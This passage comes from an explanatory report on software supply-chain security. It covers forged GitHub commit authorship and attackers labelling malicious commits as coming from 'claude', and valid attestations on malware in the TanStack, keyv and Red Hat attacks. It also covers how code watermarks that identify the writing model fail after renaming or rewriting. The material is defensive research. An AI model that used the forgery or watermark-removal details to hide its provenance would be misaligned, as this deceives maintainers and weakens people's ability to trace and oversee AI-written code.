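Holtgrave and colleagues studied 50,328 GitHub projects, each with at least five other packages depending on it. The projects came from 17 package managers and contained 25.9 million commits. The figures below exclude signatures that GitHub added.

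| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Committers who never signed | 95.4% |
| Committers who signed every commit | 2.0% |
| Projects with no signed commits | 72.1% |
| Projects with every commit signed | 0.2% |

These numbers understate how often commits are signed now, because old commits stay unsigned and the sample had more commits from 2015 than from any other year. By 2023 about half of new commits had a signature, apparently including signatures made by GitHub. Zhang and colleagues found a roughly similar rate, with signatures on 44% of the 12.5 million commits they collected.

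The most important figure for spotting forgeries is the 2.0% of committers who sign everything, because an unsigned commit looks out of place only under their names.

A failed signature isn't strong evidence of forgery either. In the NDSS sample, 18% of PGP signatures and 10% of SSH signatures failed GitHub's check. PGP is the older and far more common method. The most common reason for failure was that GitHub didn't have the public key, usually because the developer hadn't uploaded it. If most "Unverified" marks come from mistakes like this, maintainers will learn to ignore the marks.

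### Credit for other people's commits

Holtgrave and colleagues describe three ways to exploit names on GitHub. An attacker can put a trusted contributor's name on a malicious commit, or fill their own project's history with famous names to make it look respectable. In the third, which the researchers call contribution hijacking, an attacker takes credit for somebody else's real commits.

The third works because, at the time of the study, GitHub let users add an email address to their account without proving that they owned it, as long as no other account had claimed it. GitHub then credited the account with old commits that used that address. Someone could therefore appear to have worked on a well-known project for years without doing the work that Jia Tan had to do. Past contributors can prevent this by adding their old addresses to their own accounts, and the researchers suggest that maintainers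 look for unclaimed addresses and ask the contributors to claim them.

The size of this problem is a little uncertain. The study's count of 3,013,817 commits with no linked account is clear enough, but its figure of 573,043 addresses that an attacker could claim appears to include every valid address in the sample, many of which already belong to an account. A more serious finding is that 4,107 of the email domains were unregistered. Anyone who bought one could receive its mail and pass GitHub's address check, and GitHub would then verify signatures for that identity.

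The researchers present the study's headline figure, that contribution workflows "can be abused" in 85.9% of projects, as an upper bound on the projects at risk. It is based on the 7,546 projects for which they had upload records, and it counts every project where the uploader of at least one commit was not also its author and committer. That is normal when a project uses bots or copies its code from another site. Forged names are hard to find because mismatched names are part of ordinary work in most projects.

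When presenting the study, Holtgrave described attackers who list established contributors as co-authors of malicious pull requests, hoping for "more lenient code reviews".

The researchers also read 55 guides and articles that a developer might find through a search engine. Thirty warned about forged contributor names, and signing was the usual remedy. Eight recommended that projects enforce it. None mentioned contribution hijacking, and only six stressed the difference between an author and a committer. This last omission is probably the most important for AI labels, because a reader who doesn't know the difference will take a Verified badge beside "Claude" to mean that GitHub has verified Claude.

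### What developers knew about impersonation

For a study that appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 17 GitHub contributors. The contributors rated their concern about impersonation from 1 to 10 before and after watching a demonstration. If a participant agreed, the interviewers made a commit that GitHub displayed under that participant's name.

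One participant had worked at GitHub and already knew about the problem, so the researchers analysed his answers separately. None of the other 16 had known about it, and one thought that nobody could impersonate him without his password or phone. Concern rose for all but one person, and the average went from 3.9 to 7.3. Five participants worried that an attacker posing as a senior contributor could get malicious code into a project, because its owners tend to read a trusted person's changes less thoroughly.

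The study is small, ten of the 17 participants were students, and a demonstration using their own names was bound to alarm them, so I wouldn't read much into the exact scores. But it is striking that none of them was aware of the risk, because they had used the feature that makes impersonation possible. The researchers had contacted people who had made unverified commits under several addresses or under one that didn't match their profile.

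The automatic search for impersonation failed because it looked for commits that appeared in a project's history but not in the named user's history, and ordinary pull requests also produce that mismatch.

### The August worm's badge

The worm that spread from keyv in August 2026 is a good test of what the badge means, because its signatures were genuine. Aguirre expected the worm's commits to carry an AI assistant's name. The signed commits in keyv's timeline named a GitHub bot instead, but the badge presents the same problem with either name.

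| What a reader might conclude | What the signature supported |
|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the commit since GitHub signed it | True |
| GitHub's own systems created the commit | True |
| The request came with valid credentials | True, but the credentials were stolen |
| The account's owner wanted the change | No evidence, and in fact false |
| The AI or bot named as author wrote it | No evidence, and in fact false |
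| The code is safe | No evidence, and in fact false |

GitHub's check worked as designed. The attack succeeded earlier, when the worm stole the credentials, and a signature that depends on those credentials can't reveal the theft. Aguirre advises treating the badge as proof that GitHub made the commit, "not proof that a human meant to".

Aguirre doesn't report that the badge fooled any developer, so its effect on readers is a guess. Someone who glanced at a small settings change from "claude" with a green mark beside it could easily have thought the mark meant the change was official. Aguirre tells people cleaning up after the worm to look for commits by "claude" that they can't account for, including Verified ones. An investigator who filtered out Verified commits could miss the malicious ones.

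A rule requiring signed commits would not have helped, because GitHub's own signature satisfies it. To block such commits, a project would have to keep its own list of maintainers' keys and reject any commit not signed with one of them, including those signed by GitHub. Its maintainers could then no longer edit files on GitHub's website, and most projects would not accept that restriction.

### How coding agents sign

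The main agents differ a great deal, and Claude Code differs from itself depending on where it runs.

| Agent | Signature on its commits | Can an outsider spot an imitation? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's cloud agent | Yes, on every commit since April 2026 | Yes, before the merge |
| Cursor's cloud agents | Yes, on all new runs | Probably, if the project knows which identity to expect |
| Claude Code in a GitHub workflow, signing turned on | Yes, for Anthropic's official app | Yes, if GitHub signed for the app |
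| Claude Code in a GitHub workflow, default settings | None | Not from the commit alone |
| Claude Code on a developer's computer | The developer's own, if they sign at all | No |
| Codex on the web | Apparently none that GitHub accepts | Not from the commit alone |

Copilot's cloud agent now signs its commits, so an unsigned commit with Copilot as its author should make a maintainer suspicious if it appears in a new pull request. A missing signature is less reliable evidence after the merge, because GitHub's "Rebase and merge" option makes a modified copy of each commit and can't sign it for the original committer. A genuine Copilot commit can therefore end up in the project's history without a signature, so it is best to check before merging. The test also doesn't apply to a "Co-authored-by: Copilot" line, which the code editor adds to commits that developers make themselves.

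Claude Code runs the copy of Git already installed on the developer's computer. According to DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control*, every commit Claude makes therefore uses the developer's email address and signing key. Anthropic doesn't sign these commits, so no outside check can distinguish a genuine Claude Code commit from one that the developer wrote by hand and falsely attributed to Claude.

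Some honest developers make their commits look even more like the forgeries. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) recommends that people who let Claude make their commits set the author to "Claude Code", with an Anthropic email address. The post suggests that the resulting record could help companies with the EU's AI Act. But the attackers also put Claude's name in the free-text author field. A project that treats every hand-set "Claude" as an attack will wrongly accuse some contributors who were trying to be honest about using Claude.

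Anthropic also offers a version that runs inside a project's automated workflows. By default, it acts through the company's official GitHub app, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*. It also signed commits by default until July 2025, when Anthropic made signing optional so that Claude could use ordinary Git commands and work better with projects' own checks, according to the release note reproduced in devops-actions' *Claude Code Action Official* (2025). Many genuine commits from the official app have therefore probably been unsigned since then, so a missing signature doesn't show that a commit is fake.

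*Codex Web creates empty branches in repositories with required signed commits* reports that the web version of OpenAI's Codex could create a branch in such a repository but couldn't publish its commit there. This is one user's report on OpenAI's forum, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem. Robinson announced on Cursor's forum that its cloud agents now sign their commits without any setup. It is unclear how Google's Jules signs its commits. A maintainer who accepts its patches could check one known to be genuine to see whether it is signed, and by whom.

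An AI company could make unsigned imitations more visible by turning on vigilant mode for the account that its label links to. GitHub would then mark unsigned commits in that account's name as "Unverified". But it would also mark genuine commits from the large majority of developers, who don't sign theirs. The mark would become useful only if the company's tool signed all its commits.

### Should a project require signatures?

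GitHub lets a project require a verified signature on every new commit to a protected branch. This would keep out a commit like the unsigned one in Guillermo Rauch's name. It also gives investigators a starting point, because each new commit on the branch can be traced to an account, a certificate or GitHub itself. But the rule doesn't check that the author field is true, and anyone can open an account.

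Someone who steals a signing key can use it to sign commits as its owner. The August worm looked for SSH keys among other credentials, and GitHub allows developers to use the same SSH key for logging in and for signing. This makes signing easy to set up, but a thief who copies the key can do both. According to *Use Claude Code on the web*, when Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the company keeps signing keys outside the environment where the agent works. Malware in that environment shouldn't be able to copy the key, although it might still get a harmful change signed during the session.

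Since November 2024, a commit that has passed GitHub's signature check stays Verified even if the owner later removes the key, according to GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024). The change makes sense for honest developers, who can now replace a lost or expired key without casting doubt on years of old work, but a malicious commit signed with a stolen key also keeps its badge. GitHub records when it verified each commit, and nobody can edit that record. An investigator can compare the verification time with the date of the theft. A large gap between the verification time and the commit's own date may also expose backdating like IronWorm's.

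The burden on occasional contributors is harder to measure and may be larger. A person who wants to correct one line has to create a key, upload it and configure Git, and one of the guides in the NDSS study refers to the "awful user experience" of the PGP software. SSH keys are simpler, and many developers already have one. Still, in a population where 95.4% have never signed, a strict rule would probably turn away some useful fixes. A maintainer can avoid this by committing the contributor's change and signing as the committer. The signature then shows who accepted the patch but does not prove who wrote it.

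Until April 2026, projects that required signed commits could not use Copilot's cloud agent at all. *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* (2025) concluded that it was "time to relax the commit signing requirement". Dropping a protection to let an agent in seems unwise, particularly because GitHub made its agent meet the requirement within a year. Projects can reasonably expect the same of other companies' agents.

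Anyone who relies on these signatures also relies on GitHub. Only about a third of the PGP keys in the NDSS sample were available from public key servers, and SSH keys have no such servers, so outsiders mostly have to get the keys from GitHub. Holtgrave and colleagues propose a public log of signing keys, ideally independent of GitHub, so that people could check signatures themselves.

They also propose that Git add a separate signature for the author, which would help especially with AI-written patches. At present a commit can prove the agent's part or the person's, but not both. Copilot's signature proves the agent's part, and the person who set the task is named only in text, as co-author. When a developer runs Claude Code locally and signs the result, the signature proves the developer's part, and the agent is named only in text. Anthropic's workflow version partly makes up for this because,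 by default, only people with write access to the repository can call on Claude in an issue or pull request.

If a project can have only one signature on a patch, the person's is usually more useful than the agent's. The agent's signature is better evidence of which tool wrote the patch, but the person can answer a reviewer's questions and repair the code if it breaks.

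## What do Sigstore and SLSA prove?

Commit signatures protect source code, but most people install packages that a build system made from that code. Sigstore, a public signing service, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of security levels for source code and builds, cover the build step. Together they can show, through a signed record called an attestation, that a particular build system made a package from a particular version of the source. An attestation doesn't show that the source was safe, and in 2026 attackers published malware with valid attestations at least five times.

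### How a Sigstore signature works

Dana's signing key sits on her computer for years, and a thief who copies it can sign as her. Sigstore avoids this by using keys that last only minutes. Suppose the date library's maintainers release version 2.4.1, which includes Dana's fix. A workflow, which is a set of automated steps, builds the package on GitHub's servers and signs it like this:

1. GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived identity token that names the repository, workflow, branch and commit.
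2. The signing program creates a temporary pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the workflow's identity. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The program signs an attestation that includes the package's hash, then discards the private key.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature and the time.
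6. A user's tool later checks that the signature and hash match the package, that the certificate names the expected workflow, and that the log entry falls within the certificate's lifetime.

The identity check in the last step matters most. Anyone with a GitHub account can get a Sigstore certificate for their own workflow, so a tool that accepts any valid signature would accept a stranger's. The certificate identifies a workflow, not a person, so it doesn't show who started the release or whether they used a stolen login.

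The log is useful after an attack because nobody can delete an entry without being noticed. Maintainers can also watch it for unfamiliar signatures in their project's name.

### What an attestation contains

An attestation for the date library might contain the following details.

| Content | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Package: date library 2.4.1, with its hash | Is this the file I downloaded? |
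| Repository: the project's own, on GitHub | Which project's source went into it? |
| Commit: the hash of the commit that was built | Which version of the source? |
| Branch: main | Did it come from the usual release branch? |
| Workflow: the project's release workflow | Which set of steps built it? |
| Builder: a machine hosted by GitHub | Where did the build run? |

None of these details shows who wrote Dana's three lines, whether anyone reviewed them or whether they work. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) calls an attestation "a cryptographic receipt, not a policy". The user has to decide whether what the attestation records is acceptable.

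Trusted publishing lets a maintainer name the workflow that may publish a package. When the workflow runs, the registry exchanges the workflow's identity token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes, so the project doesn't need a stored password. Trusted publishing controls whether the registry accepts a release, whereas an attestation records where the release came from. On npm, a release published this way gets an attestation automatically.

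npm introduced trusted publishing in July 2025, and PyPI and RubyGems offer it too. npm accepts it alongside older login methods, so a project that switches but keeps an old publishing token can still lose that token to a thief.

### SLSA's levels

SLSA has one set of levels for builds and another for source code. SLSA's *Build* describes the build levels.

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
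|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes |
| Build L2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

npm's built-in attestations reach Level 2. This is enough to expose many impostor packages, because an attacker can't normally produce an attestation that names a repository they don't control. A typosquatter can get a valid attestation for a lookalike package, but it will name the typosquatter's own repository.

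At Level 2, users still have to trust every developer who can influence the build. Level 3 shifts that trust to the build platform, which has to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing its signing keys. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, which means trusting whoever controls that workflow.

In November, SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2, which added a Source Track covering how people write, review and manage code. The track's four levels range from keeping code in a version-control system to having a second person review every change. A source attestation can record whether a branch had protection rules, whether a change met the project's review requirements and which accounts took part. This is much closer to what a maintainer wants to know about a patch, but it doesn't show how carefully the reviewer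 read the patch.

### Valid attestations on TanStack's malware

The attack on TanStack in May 2026 is the clearest test of what these attestations prove. All 84 malicious versions, across 42 packages, had valid attestations that correctly listed TanStack's repository, its release workflow, the main branch and a GitHub-hosted machine. A user who compared them with the attestations on genuine TanStack releases would have found nothing wrong.

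Several reports described the attestations as "valid SLSA Build Level 3". The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but that the platform behind them didn't meet Level 3. It listed three guarantees that Level 3 requires and that had failed:

- One build can't plant false files in a cache that another build uses.
- A build can't get at the platform's secrets, such as its signing key.
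- One build can't affect the environment of a later build.

Sigstore's short-lived keys leave no permanent signing key to steal, but they do not remove the need to protect secrets. In TanStack's case, malware inside the release job could take the workflow's identity token and use it to get a genuine certificate. The signature then correctly identified the workflow, although TanStack's maintainers had not intended the release.

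The reply that the build "wasn't really Level 3" seems right here, because SLSA's requirements are specific and a platform that met them would have blocked the route the attacker used. Still, SLSA's maintainers have an interest in defending their standard, and the same reply could become an excuse for any failure. It also does little to help someone who installed the malware. The attestation named a builder, but users had to know for themselves which level that builder met. Security writers got this wrong, so ordinary users are unlikely to get it right.

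Level 3 would also not have addressed how the attack began. A check ran strangers' code in a trusted setting, and SLSA doesn't assess whether a project's workflows do that. In June, GitHub (2026) changed its defaults to make it harder for workflows to fetch untrusted code in such settings and to prevent less trusted workflows from altering a shared cache. These changes probably protect more projects than a higher SLSA level would, because maintainers get them without choosing a new build system.

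### An honest record of altered source

The attack on keyv in August was harder for SLSA to address because the build worked properly. Aguirre found that the attestation for version 6.0.0 passed npm's check because it accurately described a build from source that the attacker had already altered. A Level 3 platform would have produced the same package with an equally valid attestation.

Attestations look more useful in the rest of the campaign. The worm published most of its later releases with stolen tokens, and those releases typically had no attestation (Raj, 2026, *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads*). A rule requiring attestations would therefore have admitted keyv but rejected most of the later releases.

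This rule would also reject every legitimate package that lacks an attestation. A more practical version would flag a release only if it lacks an attestation and the project's earlier releases had one. It would miss malicious releases from projects that never used attestations, but it would produce fewer false alarms.

Similar cases followed. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of a code-generation package in late August, all with valid attestations. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported that in September the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised npm package that also had a valid attestation.

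### The branch that nobody checked

In one case, the attestation contained a plain warning. On 1 June 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of more than 30 packages belonging to Red Hat, which makes business software based on Linux. The attacker had access to a maintainer's GitHub account, probably through stolen credentials. Red Hat's main branch accepted only reviewed changes, so the attacker released the packages from temporary branches, one of which existed for about a second.

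npm's trusted publishing checked the repository and the name of the workflow file, which both matched. It didn't check the branch. According to BoostSecurity, PyPI uses the same model. Projects on either registry can restrict releases to particular branches through a GitHub setting called an environment, but they have to set this up themselves, and most don't.

The attestations listed the temporary branches. A tool that compared those branches with Red Hat's usual release branch would have flagged the packages, but apparently nobody ran one. npm later removed the malicious versions, but their records remain in Rekor, so investigators could confirm where the packages came from.

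BoostSecurity published its analysis before the investigation ended and inferred Red Hat's publishing settings from what the attacker managed to do, so some details may change. The main finding is reliable because anyone can read the branch name in the public log.

The researcher Adnan Khan told BoostSecurity that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". A PAT, or personal access token, lets a program act as a GitHub user. Khan meant that a thief who can't find an npm token may be able to publish with a stolen GitHub credential instead. This seems a little harsh, because removing the npm token leaves thieves one less thing to steal. But trusted publishing can't protect an account whose owner has been tricked. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a Node.js maintainer, described a campaign in which strangers posing as business contacts tried to persuade maintainers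 of widely used packages to install their software.

### The flaw reported in October 2026

Bloom Security, a company that studies how organisations use AI agents, found a different weakness in npm's trusted publishing. When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the address of the GitHub repository but not the permanent number GitHub assigns to it. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could sometimes claim the old address and publish the package from there.

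The name here was correct, unlike in typosquatting, but it had a new owner. The malicious package would have had a valid attestation naming the address that npm had on record.

Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that more than 1,500 packages were exposed, with over a million downloads a month in total. That averages fewer than 1,000 each, so most were minor packages. Bloom demonstrated the attack on packages it controlled and doesn't know whether anyone else has used it.

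Zorz's account makes the flaw sound broader than Bloom's description does. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) quotes Bloom researcher Golan Myers saying that npm relied on the address "at least until a version is first published from that repository". The exposed packages were therefore those whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing but never used it from the named repository. Packages regularly published this way were probably safe. But Zorz notes that GitHub didn't say in its statement whether older configurations were tied to the permanent number.

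Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but didn't announce a fix until 2 October. An unused configuration now expires after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. That seems like a good fix, because a forgotten configuration no longer stays open for years.

### How many projects use these tools, and who checks?

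Good figures for adoption on npm and PyPI are scarce, and even less is known about how often users check attestations, though the incidents offer some clues.

Many npm maintainers clearly still rely on stored tokens, since the August worm reached hundreds of packages by stealing them. Some projects had little choice because, until September 2026, npm allowed each package only one trusted publishing configuration. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers with several release workflows had to find workarounds or keep a long-lived token. Bloom's 1,500 packages also suggest that fewer projects use trusted publishing than have set it up.

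Some experts have been cautious about recommending it. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, called npm's version promising but "not ready for critical packages just yet". npm has since added several of the controls described here, so this judgement may be out of date.

BoostSecurity says the typical test is whether a package has an attestation from the expected repository. The Red Hat packages would have passed it. According to SLSA, verifying every attestation for every package they depend on is impractical for most organisations. It suggests relying on a trusted verifier to check the separate attestations and publish one signed summary of the result.

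AI agents make manual checks even less realistic. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Bloom sells security products for such computers, so it has a reason to stress the problem. But even at a tenth of that rate, few people would read each attestation. Bloom also reports that it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

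### What helps beyond a valid signature

The three best-documented attacks got past different defences, so a check that would have stopped one might have missed another. Some entries below are judgements about what would probably have happened.

| Check | TanStack | Red Hat | keyv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid attestation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Expected repository, workflow and builder | Missed | Missed | Missed |
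| Expected branch | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Alert on a release from a failed run | Caught, after release | No failed run reported | No failed run reported |
| Build platform that meets Level 3 | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
| Source attestation showing a second person's review | Missed | Caught | Probably caught |
| Independent rebuild from the recorded commit | Caught, if the build is repeatable | Probably missed | Missed |
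| Maintainer approval before each release | Probably stopped | Stopped | Possibly stopped |

**Expected builders.** A policy that names the expected repository, workflow and builder would have missed all three attacks, but it is still worth having. An attacker without access to the real pipeline would have to build the package on another system, and the policy would catch that. Adding the release branch to the policy takes little work and would have caught the Red Hat packages.

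**Source attestations** would have been most useful for keyv, where the malicious code reached the main branch without a recorded merge. If users' tools had required evidence of a second person's review, the release should have failed that check. But keyv would first have needed a second reviewer, which is difficult for a project with one main maintainer. Source attestations would have missed the TanStack attack because the malicious code was never in the source that the release workflow was meant to build.

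**Alerts on failed runs.** Both TanStack workflow runs that published malware failed because the malware broke the tests. The workflow had skipped its normal publishing step, so any new release at that moment should have looked suspicious. SLSA says an alert could have cut the time users were exposed "by hours".

TanStack's timeline suggests a smaller gain. The first failed run ended eight seconds after its packages appeared on npm. An alert at that point would have reached the maintainers about half an hour before the public warning did, but they would have had only about five and a half minutes to stop the second batch. The alert takes little effort to set up and is still worth having, but an attacker who left the tests working wouldn't have triggered it.

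**Independent rebuilding.** TanStack's malware came from a contaminated cache, so a rebuild on separate machines wouldn't have contained it. Users who got their packages from the rebuilder would have been safe, and comparing the two versions would have revealed the difference. But the comparison works only if building the same source twice produces identical files. Many projects haven't achieved this, because builds often include details such as the time they ran. At keyv, as with the xz archives, even a rebuild on uncompromised machines would have reproduced the malware.

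With npm's staged publishing, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, so malware that takes over a workflow can't publish on its own. BoostSecurity thinks this would have stopped the Red Hat attack. It probably would have stopped the TanStack attack too, because someone would have had to approve 84 unexpected releases. Since September, maintainers also can't approve a version until a malware scan finishes.

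TanStack had also noted in its own analysis that trusted publishing involves no review of individual releases. Staged publishing adds this review, but only for projects that turn it on. It would offer much less protection if a maintainer approved every release out of habit, or if their second proof of identity had also been stolen.

For most projects, restricting releases to a protected branch and requiring approval are probably the best first steps. A small team can set up both without waiting for its users to verify anything.

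### Could an attestation name an AI author?

SLSA's build format has fields for the builder, the source and the build settings, but no dedicated field for the model that wrote a patch. No widely adopted standard field for this seems to exist elsewhere either. SLSA provides "Verified Properties", a shared way to record facts that don't fit its levels, and someone could presumably define one for AI authorship.

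A field alone wouldn't make the claim true. Whoever signs the attestation has to be in a position to know.

| Claim | Who could credibly sign it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| This agent's service submitted the patch | The company that runs the service | Whether someone misused the agent |
| This model generated the text | The company that ran the model | Whether the company's records are right |
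| This account asked for the patch | The service that received the request | Whether the account's owner made it |
| A second person approved the patch | The site that hosts the code | How carefully they read it |
| The patch is safe | Nobody, from its origin alone | Nearly everything |

An AI company could use Sigstore to support the claim that its model wrote a patch. The company's service would sign a statement containing the model's name and the patch's hash, and Rekor would record it. An attacker could type "claude" into a commit but couldn't produce the company's signed statement. They could sign a similar statement with Sigstore, but the certificate would carry their own identity instead of the company's.

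The statement would no longer match the agent's patch if Dana tidied even one line, because the hash would change. The same could happen when a maintainer combines several commits into one. The company would also have to sign from its own servers, because a signature made with Dana's identity would again show only what Dana claimed.

A user who wanted to know which model wrote part of the date library would therefore need an unbroken chain of records. The package's attestation would identify the commit, a source attestation would link the commit to its pull request, and the AI company's statement would have to match the patch in that pull request. The tools for the package end of that chain already exist, but those for the AI company's end are mostly missing.

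For now, even people who work on these standards use plain text to disclose an AI's help. SLSA's post about the TanStack attestations ends with a line crediting Claude with helping to write it, which readers have to take on trust.

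## Can a watermark or coding style show which model wrote a patch?

The labels covered so far are separate from the patch's code and can be lost, for example when a maintainer squashes its commits. A watermark or a model's coding style is part of the code itself, so it stays when someone copies the code elsewhere. But both give only statistical evidence, and most patches are too short to contain much of it.

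### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it works out how likely each possible token is, then picks one partly at random. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely studied way to watermark the output. Before each pick, a secret key marks a fraction γ of all tokens as favoured, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose one of them. In many versions the favoured set depends on the preceding tokens, so it keeps changing. Readers don't notice the watermark because a suitable favoured word is almost always available.

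Someone with the key can work out which tokens were favoured and count them. If a text has T tokens and s of them were favoured, the detector computes

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here γT is the number of favoured tokens expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation around that number. The higher z is, the less likely chance alone would be to produce a count that high.

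Suppose γ is 0.25 and a text has 200 tokens. Chance would give about 50 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.12. If the text has 90, z is 40 divided by 6.12, or about 6.5, which unmarked text would reach roughly once in a billion tries. A 20-token patch with the same share of favoured tokens would have 9 where chance would give 5, so its z would be only about 2.1. Around 4% of unmarked texts this short would score at least as high, so a project that used this score as its threshold would wrongly flag about 40 of every 1,000 human-written patches of that length. With this share of favoured tokens, a patch would need about 75 tokens to reach a z of 4.

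Google and Anthropic use another kind of watermark, which picks each token using the key in place of the usual random number and doesn't make any token more likely. The detector checks whether the tokens fit the key more often than chance would explain.

### Why code carries a weaker mark

A watermark can only work where the model could reasonably have written something else. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives "2 + 2 =" as an example of text with only one right continuation. Code has many such constraints, because keywords, brackets and the names of existing functions have to be exact. Anthropic therefore expects code to carry less of its watermark than most other text, and gives comments as one place where the model still has a choice of words.

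Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a real choice for only 50 of a patch's 200 tokens. It picks favoured tokens for 45% of those 50, and the other 150 are favoured at the chance rate of 25%. The patch then has about 60 favoured tokens, and z falls from 6.5 to 1.6. A detector that could ignore the 150 fixed tokens would get a z of about 3.3.

Two watermarks for code, SWEET and STONE, are designed to exploit this. SWEET acts only where the model has several plausible tokens, and STONE skips tokens that belong to the programming language's syntax. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) corrected three errors in STONE's published program and retested it on 820 samples from a small open model. The detector found 42.8% of the marked code when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked code, and 60.4% when set to wrongly flag 5%. Choi and colleagues were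 promoting a rival method, but they attribute the weak result mainly to the programs being short, which fits the arithmetic above.

Watermarking can also break the code. *RMCW* (2026) compared several general text watermarks on MBPP, a standard set of short Python tasks with tests, using the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Each watermark reduced the share of programs that passed the tests, to 13.3% in the worst case.

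### Watermarks designed for code

A watermark can be in the choice of variable names or equivalent expressions, rather than in the choice of individual tokens. Programmers can name a variable almost anything, and can often write the same expression in several ways.

*PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) puts the watermark in a program's names and comments. A secret key selects a set of letters, and the prompt includes an instruction to start names and comments with them. The detector compares these first letters with those in ordinary human code. If a program fails its tests or the mark is too weak, the model gets feedback and tries again. This works without access to the model's internals, so a company could use it with a model it rents. To tell several models apart, the company would need a different key for each.

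Fahad and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on MBPP and HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found 64% to 97% of watermarked programs, with the lowest rate for Claude on HumanEval and the highest for Gemini on MBPP. Between 89% and 97% of the watermarked programs passed their tests. On MBPP, the pass rate was about 30 percentage points higher than for the same models without a watermark. The more detailed prompt and repeated attempts probably explain this improvement, since the watermark can't, so the experiment doesn't show how the watermark itself affects the pass rate.

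Other methods add the mark after the model has written the code. Choi and colleagues' method hides a 24-bit identifier, enough to distinguish nearly 17 million models or versions. It varies the style of variable names and chooses between equivalent forms such as "x <= 1" and "1 >= x", and it uses error correction to repair damage to the mark. Changing the spacing or comments has no effect because the detector uses the program's structure. On 1,750 unchanged Python files, it recovered every identifier and raised no false alarms.

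The results after renaming are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Its figure of 97.6% after eight variables were renamed comes from files averaging 94 lines, with the strongest error correction. With the weakest error correction, the figure was 58.8% for code from GPT-4.1, 24.4% for code from Llama 4 and 1.6% for the smallest files, which averaged about 42 lines. Dana's three-line fix would be too short to hold the identifier.

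A maintainer might also object to the marked code because it mixes naming styles that most projects keep separate. A style checker could flag the mark, or a reviewer could ask Dana to remove it. Choi and colleagues checked that every marked file still parsed, which is a weaker test than running it. One of their changes turns "a + b" into "b + a", which gives the same result for numbers but a different one when the program is joining two pieces of text.

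Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RoCoMark*, focused on a harder problem, detecting a watermark after another language model has rewritten the code. They trained their watermark to survive such rewrites. More than 99.7% of marked programs still passed their tests. The mark carries only four bits, enough for 16 identifiers. After MiMo-V2.5-Pro rewrote the code, the detector found 46% of the marks, with a false alarm rate of 4.6%. Two older methods found 41% and 36%.

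The table compares four of these methods. Some results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a detector ranks a random marked program above a random unmarked one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These scores aren't directly comparable with the percentages.

| Method | Source of the figures | Unchanged code | After small edits | After a model rewrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
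| STONE | Choi and colleagues | 42.8% found at 1% false alarms | 39.5% after eight renames | – |
| PromptMark | Fahad and colleagues | AUROC 0.98 | 0.95 with comments removed | 0.71 |
| 24-bit identifier | Choi and colleagues | 100% recovered | 58.8% after eight renames (GPT-4.1's code) | 0% to 1.6% with strong models |
| RoCoMark | Zhang and colleagues | AUROC 0.97 | About 0.90 with half the variables renamed | 0.74 on average |

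Choi and colleagues produced the results in the last column by asking the models to refactor the code and keep its behaviour the same. Developers do this every day, so such results don't require a determined attacker.

They also proved that a mark added after generation, using only names and equivalent expressions, cannot survive a rewrite that depends only on what the program does, because such a rewrite makes all those choices afresh. Real models work from the original text and keep some of it, which is presumably why RoCoMark's detector still does better than guessing. Weaker models keep more. GPT-3.5 left 32.8% of the 24-bit identifiers readable, far more than newer models did. *SWaRL* (2026) reports that rewriting lowered its AUROC by only 3.45% on HumanEval and 9.40% on MBPP, but this result should be treated with caution because the rewriting model was small, with three billion parameters.

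Better models may make watermarking harder in another way. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) used Llama models of several sizes to rewrite code and add a mark. The larger models produced more working programs, but their marks were harder to detect. A likely reason is that stronger models more often give one next token most of the probability, which leaves fewer places where a watermark can change the choice.

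Nearly all these tests used complete functions or files. A patch to an existing project can vary even less, because it has to use the project's names and conventions.

### Hard to remove or hard to forge

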